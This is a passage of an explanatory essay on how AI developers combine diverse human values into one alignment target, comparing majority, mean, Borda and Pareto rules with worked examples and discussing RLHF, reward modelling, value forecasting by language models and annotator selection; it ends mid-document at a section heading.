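# Turning a distribution of human values into one alignment target: majority, mean and Pareto rules compared

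## From many people's values to one reward function

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. People disagree about what those norms require. Some want an AI system to help any adult with a risky but legal request, and others want it to refuse. A developer who trains one system for all of them must turn their differing views into one pattern of behaviour.

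Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured different ways of counting votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers face the same kind of problem and should borrow from the theory instead of reinventing it.

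### Value distributions and alignment targets

A value distribution describes which values or preferences a population holds and what share of the population holds each. It usually comes from surveys. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of four language models with human answers to 101 questions drawn from the World Values Survey, across 13 combinations of language and country. The human answers form a value distribution because they show what percentage of people gave each reply to each question. A distribution can also be a forecast, as in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026), though even a perfect forecast of what people will value is not yet an alignment target.

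An alignment target is the single objective or ranking of behaviours that a developer trains a system to follow. In current practice, it often begins as a list. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes targets as enumerations of values and behavioural traits, and analyses 66 values found in modern ones. But a list alone doesn't determine which value takes priority when two conflict. For example, it may include both candour and kindness, and a user will eventually ask a question to which the candid reply is unkind. However the model responds, its training has in effect ranked one value above the other.

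The same problem arises when people disagree with each other. Suppose 60 per cent of a population wants the system to answer a certain question and 40 per cent wants it to decline. These figures fully describe the population's preferences on this question, but they don't determine what the system should do. It could always answer, answer at random six times in ten, or give a partial answer that nobody asked for but most people could accept. If the system must treat everyone the same way, somebody has to rank these policies and give a reason for the ranking beyond the percentages.

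### Utility, and what a comparison reveals

Ways of ranking options are easier to compare if we can put a number on how good each option is in one person's view. Economists call this number utility. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 10, 6 and 3 carry the same information as 10, 9 and 0. It is cardinal if the sizes of the gaps matter too. The two sets of numbers then describe people with different values, because the middle option is a moderate compromise for the first person but almost as good as the best option for the second.

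Gambles are one way to give meaning to the gaps between options. If someone is indifferent between getting the middle option for certain and tossing a fair coin for the best or the worst, the middle option sits halfway between the other two on that person's scale. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions on a person's choices among gambles under which such a scale exists. According to a chapter summary from the technical publisher Manning, these conditions rarely hold cleanly in open-ended language tasks.

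Comparing different people's utility scales is a further, disputed step. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied, in effect, that a planner who wants to rank outcomes by social welfare may be justified in using more than people's preference orderings, including measures of welfare that can be compared across people. Anyone who averages utilities across people accepts Sen's position, at least for that purpose.

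AI developers seldom ask people for utilities. Instead, they ask for pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator (a person who judges outputs, usually for pay) sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They do this because people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling out what makes it acceptable, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. But a comparison is ordinal, meaning that it records which response the annotator preferred but not whether they found the other one slightly clumsy or appalling.

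Some developers collect strengths of preference through ratings on a scale. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to discard the strengths and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 models were an exception, because their training used the strength of each preference to set the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

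### The Bradley-Terry model

A pile of comparisons is not yet a reward function, meaning a rule that gives every possible output a score, which training then pushes the system to raise. The usual bridge from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each output x has a hidden score r(x), and that the chance of an annotator preferring x to y depends only on the difference between their scores:

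P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

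To fit the model, the developer takes the record of who preferred what and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. This means minimising the total of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the recorded comparisons. Each term is large when the fitted scores give the actual choice a low probability. If there are only two outputs and three quarters of the comparisons favour x, the best-fitting score for x exceeds the other output's score by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

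That lead of 1.1 is compatible with two very different populations. Each person might pick x three times out of four, or three people in four might always pick x while the fourth always rejects it. If each annotator contributes a single comparison and the developer pools them, the data look the same either way. The standard method in effect assumes the first case. Halpern and colleagues write that it treats annotators as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. This assumption seems fair when annotators are judging whether a summary is accurate, but it is much less fair when they disagree because their values differ.

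There is some debate about how far to trust the model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it came from the study of matches between players, and that it remains unclear why it should turn comparisons of text into rewards, particularly when annotators compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Lambert considers the model an approximation that often works well, rather than a law of nature.

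### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The training method that made this machinery famous is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert sets it out in three steps.

1. The developer takes a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it on example answers until it can follow a user's questions.
2. Annotators compare pairs of the model's outputs, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices. This "reward model" is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, so it can also score outputs that no annotator has seen.
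3. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The third step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward function only approximates what people want, so optimising it without restraint tends to produce outputs that score well but are not good. In the ideal result of this step, as Halpern and colleagues give it, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

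When people disagree, the exponential can turn a narrow majority into a system that almost always gives the majority's answer. Take two answers that start out equally likely, and suppose people prefer one of them in 55 per cent of comparisons. Its fitted reward is about 0.2 higher. With β at 10, training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(2), or roughly 7.4, so the system gives it 88 per cent of the time. A larger β would push that share closer to 100 per cent.

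RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes instruction training like that in step 1 and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Related methods include direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a set of principles and a second model judges outputs by them. None of these methods removes the disagreement. Constitutional AI shifts it to the principles, since, as Conitzer and colleagues note, someone must still decide who has a say in them and how to put them together.

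### The order of work

Turning a distribution of values into a trained system involves five tasks, which are useful to separate even though real projects often combine them. The developer describes the value distribution, decides whose values count, chooses a rule for combining them, trains the system on the result, and tests the trained system. In the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025) stress that technical design choices at each stage involve value judgments.

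Developers can easily decide whose values count by accident. Conitzer and colleagues start from a "stakeholder population", everyone the system will affect, and note that developers have recruited annotators through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. If these contractors are unrepresentative, a system trained with a reward model fitted to their pooled labels "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

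An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes many people's preferences and returns one collective ranking, choice or score. It might seem that any sensible rule would give much the same result. Conitzer and colleagues have a small example to the contrary, with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
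| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count awards two points for each first place and one for each second. Z gets 25 points, Y 24 and X 20, so Z wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Z with six, and transfers those six ballots to the voters' next choices. X then beats Y by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle (X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X). It discards the narrowest majority, X's one-vote win over Y, so Y wins. The same ballots therefore produce a different winner under each method. The textbook's chapter *Aggregation* concludes that the choice of rule is itself a value judgment.

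Most of the argument about alignment targets turns on majority voting, averaging and Pareto efficiency, which have short definitions:

- Under majority rule, of two options, the one that more people prefer ranks higher.
- Under the mean rule, also called the utilitarian rule, the choice goes to the option with the highest average utility across the population.
- An option is Pareto efficient when no other option is better for someone and worse for no one.

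Usage of the term "Pareto" varies a little. Halpern and colleagues use "Pareto efficiency" as another name for unanimity, the requirement that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option ranks higher.

A developer who doesn't choose an aggregation rule still applies one through training. Training minimises a loss function, a measure of error such as the −log P above. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. For standard RLHF, *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the implicit rule is a form of the Borda count.

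Testing comes last because, as Halpern and colleagues warn, a reward model can have every desirable property of a voting rule while the language model trained on it lacks them. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* also reports that training a model on a narrow set of behaviours changes its behaviour in unrelated situations, in ways developers did not expect. Developers can therefore find out what target a system has learned only by examining its behaviour.

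### A four-option example

A small example shows how the rules differ. An AI system gets a contested request, such as one for a detailed plan for a ten-day water-only fast. It can answer in full (A), decline (B), give general information and refer the user to a doctor (C), or answer evasively (D). One hundred people have views about what it should do. They fall into two groups, and the members of each group agree with one another. The table gives each person's utility for each option, from 0 to 10.

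| Answer | Group 1 (55 people) | Group 2 (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Answer in full | 10 | 0 |
| B. Decline | 3 | 10 |
| C. General information and a referral | 6 | 6 |
| D. Answer evasively | 2 | 5 |

These hypothetical numbers contain more information than real data would. They are cardinal, and a point means as much to one person as to another, an assumption Arrow rejected. If annotators only compared pairs of answers, we would learn only that Group 1 ranks them A, C, B, D and Group 2 ranks them B, C, D, A.

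Even with all this information and no doubt about who counts, majority voting and averaging select different answers from this table, and more than one answer is Pareto efficient.

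## Forecasting values and specifying a target are separate tasks

In a real project, the 55 and the 45 in that table would come from a survey, which would go out of date. A developer who expects a system to stay in use for years might ask how the split will change over that time. Ghenis has tested whether language models can forecast such changes, with mixed results.

### How well language models forecast values

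The study uses the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, with more than 75,000 American respondents to date. For each question, Ghenis took the percentage of people giving the more liberal answer, showed a model earlier figures, and asked it for a single number for a later year. The later survey was hidden from the model and used to check its forecast, a design called a temporal holdout.

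In the broadest test, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct forecast the 2024 answers to 16 questions from a 2010 starting point. It was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, while a naive forecast of no change since 2010 was off by 9.2. Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right for 15 of the 16 questions, although the detailed results mark two as wrong. One of these is a technicality, because the share of people calling themselves liberal didn't change. For the other, the model forecast a slight fall in opposition to the death penalty, which rose from 32 to 40 per cent. The model also underestimated fast changes in opinion. It forecast that 46 per cent would support legal abortion for any reason, but support rose from 44 to 60 per cent.

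This is less impressive than a true 14-year forecast, because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and may have included the survey results of the 2010s, as Ghenis acknowledges. A cleaner test, covering only two questions, used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. On legalising marijuana, GPT-4o forecast 73 per cent support and the survey found 68.5. On same-sex relations, the share of Americans answering "not wrong at all" had risen from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69 per cent for 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 66 to 72. The survey found 55, so repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error.

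It isn't clear how much of that fall came from people changing their minds. The survey used face-to-face interviews until 2020, a mixture of methods in 2021 and mainly web forms after that, and people may answer sensitive questions more candidly on a web form. Ghenis could not separate this effect from a real shift in attitudes.

The 90 per cent intervals contained the survey result only about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and the statistical baselines did no better. Ghenis then used the 2024 results to decide how much to widen the model's intervals for longer forecasts. One widened interval, for support for legal marijuana in 2050, has an upper bound of 103 per cent, although support cannot exceed 100 per cent.

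The study also reports the models' advantage over standard time-series methods inconsistently, as a factor of 2.2 in its introduction and 1.44 (9.2 divided by 6.4) in its conclusion. The larger figure probably comes from a comparison with the historical mean, which appears in *Simulating Values*, a book chapter about the same research. The chapter gives GPT-4o an average error of 4.8 points, against 10.6 for the historical mean and 7.2 for a straight-line extrapolation. GPT-4o's advantage is therefore 2.2 over the historical mean, which is easy to beat when opinion has been moving one way for decades, but 1.5 over the straight line. The chapter also puts acceptance of same-sex relations in 2022 at 72 per cent, compared with 61 in the study, which makes the fall to 55 look nearly three times as large.

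GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a clean test needs an old model because a newer one may have been trained on the answers. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether newer models would forecast better. It compared 35 models of up to 70 billion parameters. One task was to predict how participants in a long-running American panel study would answer in 2019, given their answers since 1986. Larger models were much better at reproducing opinions at a single point in time, but improved more slowly at forecasting people's later answers and at simulating groups that English-language web text represents poorly. Such forecasts are therefore likely to be least reliable for the people whose views are already hardest to find.

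### The case for forecasting anyway

These errors seem less serious because ignoring change is also a forecast. A developer who trains a system on this year's preferences and leaves it in use for a decade assumes that values won't change. That assumption is the naive baseline, which was less accurate than the forecasts.

Ghenis points out that today's preferences reflect limited information, time pressure, scarcity and political manipulation. If training copies the preferences, it also copies the effects of those constraints, and a widely used system might help keep them in place. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) called this "value lock-in" and described how it could reinforce itself. People pick up norms and phrases from a model, these become more common in what people write, and the next model trains on that writing.

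Some evidence supports parts of this story. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models match recent public opinion better than older opinion, possibly because the feedback comes from people living now. That is good for current users, but a fixed model will fall behind as opinion changes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the diversity of concepts dropped when new model versions were released, which it presents as partial support. The timing suggests a link, though a new version may also attract different users with different questions.

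Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, developed the fullest technical version of the case. They trained 18 language models on historical texts, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for people of those times. An alignment method then receives preference data one century at a time. Depending on the task, it must keep up with changing values, anticipate later ones, or, in the hardest one, influence the stand-ins without holding back their development. The simplest extrapolation method did not come first in any comparison. The winner was always either a more elaborate extrapolation method or one that only followed current values. The method that followed current values narrowly won one of the two comparisons on the anticipation task. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and say that the stand-in models are limited in how well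 they reflect historical trends.

I think the case shows that a target needs some way to change, but it is less clear that forecasting is the right way. Retraining on fresh surveys deals with ordinary ageing, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat over a year or two. Fresh surveys don't deal with the feedback loop, since they measure people whom earlier systems have already influenced. But a system trained towards forecast values would also influence people towards the forecast, helping to make it come true.

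### Shares without a rule

Suppose the forecasts were perfect. In the four-option example, the developer would know that 55 people in 100 will want the system to answer in full. Majority rule requires only this information and picks A. The mean rule also requires the utilities in the table, and with them it picks B. Ghenis names voting, averaging and Pareto as candidate rules but does not choose one, and lists this as a limitation of the study.

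A forecast sometimes already contains an aggregation rule. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how answers to the World Values Survey would change in China and the United States. They divided respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups, and gave each group a single "representative answer" to each question, the one that most of its members chose. A group that splits 51 to 49 therefore looks the same as one that splits 95 to 5, so a shift of two points can appear as a complete reversal and a shift of forty may not appear at all. If our hundred people formed one such group, the forecast would be "A", which leaves out Group 2 before anyone has discussed an aggregation rule.

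This may be acceptable for studying broad social trends, as Pi and colleagues set out to do, but it is a poor input for an alignment target. Qiu and colleagues separate the two tasks more carefully. Their framework distinguishes modelling how values change from "value choice", which is deciding what the system should do about those changes.

### Prediction and prescription

A prediction that people will value something is not, by itself, a reason to act on that value now. Ghenis accepts this and treats forecasts as information for democratic debate, without "normative authority" of their own. Ghenis also recommends banning their use to override people's explicit present preferences without a democratic mandate. *Simulating Values*, by contrast, makes the projected values the alignment target.

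The 2024 survey offers a way to test the bolder view. Suppose GPT-4o had correctly forecast the fall to 55 per cent. I suspect few supporters of value forecasting would say that the forecast gave a developer in 2021 a reason to make a system less accepting of same-sex relations. But then a forecast rise wouldn't be a reason to make one more accepting either. A forecast rise persuades people because they believe the later view is better, and that belief needs its own defence.

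A predicted change in values is evidence about what we should value if the change will come from learning something. Similarly, someone who knows that a doctor will revise a diagnosis after seeing the test results has a good reason to revise it now. The prediction is not evidence if the change will come from propaganda, exhaustion or the influence of AI systems. A series of survey percentages doesn't distinguish between these causes.

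The scoring can also introduce the assumption that later values are better. On the tasks that measure progress, a method scores well by coming close to the values of later centuries, with extra weight on the latest. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior view about the direction of moral progress. Such scoring seems right for the abolition of slavery, one of their examples, but only because we already think slavery was wrong. The same kind of rule would have rewarded whatever values had come later.

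One might argue instead that future people will have to live with the systems we build, so their preferences deserve weight whether or not they are wiser than ours. This is a serious argument, but it is about whose preferences should count, and it would need to be defended as a claim about that.

### Choosing the conditions

Ghenis replies that the failed forecast addressed the wrong question. For alignment, what Americans will say in a particular year matters less than what people would value given material abundance, good information, time to deliberate and freedom from manipulation. On this view, we should forecast for scenarios instead of dates, and the drop in 2024 may be short-term noise from a polarised election year.

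The main evidence is that, in 2024, 43 per cent of the lowest-income quarter of respondents said same-sex relations were not wrong at all, compared with 67 per cent of the highest-income quarter. If prosperity causes the difference, a richer society might move towards the higher figure. Ghenis recognises that education and city life could explain the gap instead. Even if being richer than one's neighbours does change people's views, the effect might not carry over to a world in which everyone is rich.

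My larger worry is that much of what looks like a result of the forecast comes from the choice of conditions. People can dispute even conditions that sound like neutral improvements, such as abundance and calm deliberation. Some religious traditions hold that comfort dulls moral perception, and people who share that view have no reason to defer to what they would think if they were comfortable. People can also disagree about how to separate noise from signal. Someone who believes media pressure drove the long rise in acceptance will see the rise as the distortion and the fall as the correction. Ghenis calls these "inherently political choices" and notes that assuming persistent inequality and polarised media would produce a different forecast.

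Moving to scenarios also gives up the ability to check forecasts against data, which is the study's first argument for forecasting over asking philosophically what ideal people would want. We could check the figure of 69 per cent, and it was wrong, but nobody can survey a post-scarcity population that has finished deliberating.

### Extrapolated and reflective targets

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed the best-known target of this hypothetical kind: a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people we wish we were. It starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but defeat his purpose. Extrapolation applies the same idea to moral growth. The system works out what Fred,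 and everyone else, would want after years of learning and arguing with other people.

The word "coherent" refers to aggregation. Yudkowsky says that coherence is not a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. If we could put strength on a scale, 60 people at strength 1 would lose to 10 people at strength 7, by 60 to 70. Weighing preferences by strength is closer to the mean rule than to majority rule. Unlike averaging, though, Yudkowsky's proposal requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Later in the same essay, he moves these rules out of the initial design because he fears they would make it too hard to change.

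When people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the system is supposed to leave options open and wait. Waiting is sensible for decisions about the distant future, but less helpful when a user wants a reply. If the system delays answering the request for a fasting plan until humanity agrees, it has in effect declined, which is the option Group 2 most prefers.

A developer could instead tie the target to a process of reflection that people actually carry out. For example, the system might follow the conclusions of a citizens' assembly that has heard evidence for several months. Participants can then object when others speak for them, and anyone can see the outcome. This is slow and expensive, and *Simulating Values* offers forecasting as a cheaper approximation. But if the assembly never meets, nobody learns whether the forecast of its conclusions was right.

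None of these targets avoids the choice of an aggregation rule. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that extrapolated volition has the structure of social choice, so its designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any process that reconsiders them must already use some version of them. Baum notes that women first got the vote in several countries when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers choose the starting point and hopes that the process can then revise its own rules. His essay leaves open whether different starting points would lead to the same result.

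### The distribution as the target

If every rule is contestable, one option is to use none. *Simulating Values* describes a hypothetical future population in which 30 per cent of people put individual liberty first, 25 per cent collective welfare, 20 per cent environmental stewardship and 15 per cent spiritual aims, while the rest hold other views. It proposes using the distribution itself as the target, rather than any single value system.

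A full distribution keeps information that a single answer loses, and a developer who has it can change the aggregation rule later without running a new survey. But a system that must act needs a way to choose an action based on the distribution. The chapter gives four guidelines for this, each of which is a partial decision rule.

For the fasting request, choosing actions that "score well across multiple value systems" could mean B, which has the highest average, or C, which gives everyone a 6. The system should also be cautious when value systems disagree, but here caution probably means declining, which sides with Group 2. It should avoid catastrophic violations of the values of any significant fraction of people. Option A gives Group 2 a utility of zero, and someone would have to set thresholds to decide whether that is catastrophic and whether a group half the size would still be significant.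 Finally, the system should support conditions in which different value systems can coexist, which gives little guidance about a fasting plan.

The guidelines are reasonable, but they conflict, and ranking them amounts to choosing an aggregation rule. Answering at random, in proportion to the share of people who hold each view, would be another such rule, but it has its own difficulties.

### How a forecast error passes through a rule

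Since a rule is needed in any case, we can ask what happens when its input is wrong. Let s be the share of the population in Group 1, and keep each group's utilities as they were. The average utilities are then:

- A: 10s
- B: 3s + 10(1 − s) = 10 − 7s
- C: 6

Option D averages 5 − 3s, which is always below B's average of 10 − 7s, so we can ignore it. B beats C, which averages 6, when s is below 4/7 (about 57.1 per cent). A beats C when s is above 60 per cent. The mean rule therefore selects B when s is below 4/7, C when s is between 4/7 and 60 per cent, and A when s is higher. Under majority rule, the choice changes only at one half, from B to A.

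| Share in Group 1 | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Mean rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4.80 | 6.64 | 6.00 | B | B |
| 55% | 5.50 | 6.15 | 6.00 | B | A |
| 58% | 5.80 | 5.94 | 6.00 | C | A |
| 69% | 6.90 | 5.17 | 6.00 | A | A |

Suppose the true share is 55 per cent but the forecast is 69, the same error GPT-4o made on same-sex relations. The mean rule then switches from declining to answering in full, which lowers average utility from 6.15 to 5.5 and moves Group 2 from its best option to its worst. Majority rule picks A with either figure.

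Majority rule did better here because the true share was further from its threshold in the direction of the error. This doesn't show that it copes better with bad forecasts in general. With a true share of 55 per cent, an error of 6.4 points, the average in Ghenis's broadest test, can make either rule choose wrongly. A forecast of 61.4 per cent wrongly switches the mean rule to A and leaves majority rule unaffected. If the forecast is 48.6 per cent, only majority rule changes, wrongly switching to B.

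The rules do differ in how much a small error can lower average utility. Near one of the mean rule's thresholds, the competing options have almost the same average, so mistaking 55 per cent for 58 moves the choice from B to C but lowers average utility by only 0.15. Near an even split, A averages about 5 and B about 6.5, so a tiny error can move majority rule between options with very different averages. A defender of majority rule could fairly answer that average utility is the wrong measure, and that when the split is nearly even, either choice overrules about half the population.

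Reporting uncertainty has limited value here. The averages are linear functions of s, so the mean rule's choice depends only on the expected share, not on the width of the interval around it. A developer might also check whether the choice changes anywhere within the interval. But every value in GPT-4o's interval of 66 to 72 per cent is above the threshold of 60, so this check would not have revealed that the answer was wrong.

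Some prediction errors do less harm than others. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied systems that predict how each individual would vote and then combine the predictions. They had been building one to decide which organisation should receive each donation to a food charity, and its models predicted about 90 per cent of people's pairwise choices correctly. They proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option is ahead of another by a moderate margin in the true scores, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. A large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities lacks this guarantee.

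The proof assumes that errors are random and independent for each voter, so they tend to cancel out. GPT-4o's error applied to the whole population, so simulating more voters would not have reduced it. In the four-option example, where a first place is worth three points, the Borda count picks C when Group 1 has 55 per cent of the population. It switches to A once the share passes two thirds, so a forecast of 69 per cent would have changed the result as well.

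## Deciding who counts and whether one target is needed

In the four-option example, Group 1 makes up 55 per cent of the hundred people someone chose to count. Suppose those hundred are all users of the system, and the developer decides to count 20 of their relatives as well, all of whom share Group 2's views. Group 1 falls to 46 per cent of the enlarged population, and majority rule switches from answering in full to declining, even though nobody has changed their mind and the rule is the same.

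### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum's names for the three choices that designers can't leave to the AI are standing (whose views to include), measurement and aggregation.

Elections exclude children, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Leaving them out could skew the alignment target, since young people are, for example, generally more accepting of gay and transgender people. Baum thinks parents protect their children's interests to some extent and worries more about future generations, who could vastly outnumber us and can't be surveyed. If some AI systems ever deserved a say, their owners could copy them until they outvoted everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals, though someone would have to appoint them.

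Measuring values is difficult because one person can hold several views. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, and one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. A designer could argue that either car follows her real values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The measured rates ran from minus 6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of this spread came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how they were asked.

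Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate view but many, and that the one a developer finds depends on the choices above. Developers who consult the public to avoid imposing their own ethics can therefore only reduce how much they impose.

The argument is weaker where people agree. Everyone in the four-option example prefers declining (B) to an evasive answer (D), so no weighting of the two groups ranks D above B. But developers mostly consult the public about contested requests, where these choices matter a lot.

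### How a labelling pool sets the weights

A developer who never assigns explicit weights to groups still weights them by recruiting annotators. If members of Group 1 are 1.5 times as likely as members of Group 2 to sign up, Group 1 makes up 65 per cent of the pool. The mean rule then picks A instead of B, as if each member of Group 1 had 1.5 votes.

How much each person contributes also matters. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to post obscenities. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle.

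*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the choice of annotators changes the labels. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Two annotators in the same pool can easily disagree, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these, counting "tie" as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. In a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts differed on 30.5 per cent of comparisons and named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent.

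The 9.2 per cent figure depends on the denominator and on how one treats ties. It represents about 265 comparisons, or only 2.5 per cent of the full dataset if every split pool counts as a tie. Another way of breaking ties raises the share of reversals to 29.8 per cent. Some of the gap may also have little to do with expertise. The two experts disagreed on half of all items, and with only two per item, the data can't show how often one pair of experts would reverse another.

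Jha then ranked the six models by how often annotators preferred their answers, once with each pool's labels. The two rankings were identical, but Jha shows that this was mostly because the models were far enough apart, not because the choice of pool hardly matters. Changing pools moved a model's win rate by up to 2.8 percentage points, and most neighbouring models were about that far apart or further. One pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38 per cent chance of swapping places.

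When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one of the six models changed position in 28 per cent of the samples. If the disturbance stayed the same but the same range held more models, the chance of at least one change would rise to 86 per cent for ten models and 99.97 per cent for twenty. This extrapolation assumes that the pool affects each model independently, which can barely be tested with six models.

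For an alignment target, the labels on individual items matter more than the leaderboard. Jha expects the disagreement to carry over to reward models but did not train any. The study tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A reward model is trained on many comparisons, so some reversals should cancel out. They won't if the two groups differ consistently, for instance if experts nearly always prefer the more cautious answer about fasting.

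To set the weights deliberately, Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies. They also propose training a model to predict how different kinds of evaluator would rate an output, then averaging its predictions over a simulated sample that matches the affected population. This corrects for differences in who signed up to evaluate, but the predictions will be weakest for groups that rarely signed up.

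People's values could also be weighted unequally. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that judgments about harmful content should sometimes come from the people it would harm most, partly because they know more about its effects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think the right weights may differ between stages of development, from collecting data to choosing what to optimise. They want a democratic process to set the weights, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. Choosing the council's members would again raise the question of who counts, though at least in public.

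### Several targets instead of one

So far we have assumed that the developer needs a single target. Conitzer and colleagues compare the situation to a group choosing a restaurant, whose members can split up if they disagree strongly. Developers can similarly use more than one target, and Halpern and colleagues survey several ways to do so.

One approach is to sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by their patterns of choices, and fit a separate reward function to each group. The result depends on how the developer defines the groups, much as an election can depend on how its districts are drawn.

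Several of the survey's authors have developed a method that skips the sorting. It fits a small set of weighted reward functions so that together they match the observed disagreement. If 55 per cent of people prefer A to C, then functions with 55 per cent of the total weight should score A above C. In the four-option example, two functions, one for each group, match the disagreement exactly.

However, the functions can match the comparisons without describing real people. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In a second population, half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so pooled comparisons can't distinguish them, even though the natural compromise is Y in the first and X in the second.

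A developer can sample from such a collection, so that the system may follow a different function each time. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling keeps answers varied, which is valuable in creative work. It works less well for the fasting request, where a member of Group 2 would get the unwanted full plan more than half the time.

The system could also present several views in one reply. This suits a question such as whether eating meat is wrong, provided someone decides which views to include. It doesn't suit the fasting request, because a reply containing both the full plan and a refusal still gives the user the plan.

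Personalisation departs furthest from a single target. The developer assumes that people's reward functions are mixtures of a few common components and estimates each user's mixture from a handful of choices. The table compares personalisation with sampling and with two single targets, assuming that people care only about the answers they receive themselves.

| Arrangement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
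|---|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 3 | 10 | 6.15 |
| C for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
| A or B at random, 55 to 45 | 6.85 | 4.5 | 5.79 |
| Each group gets its favourite | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

On that assumption, personalisation is far better than any single target, and there is no need to choose between aggregation rules. The assumption is often nearly true for tone, length and format.

### When one act affects everyone

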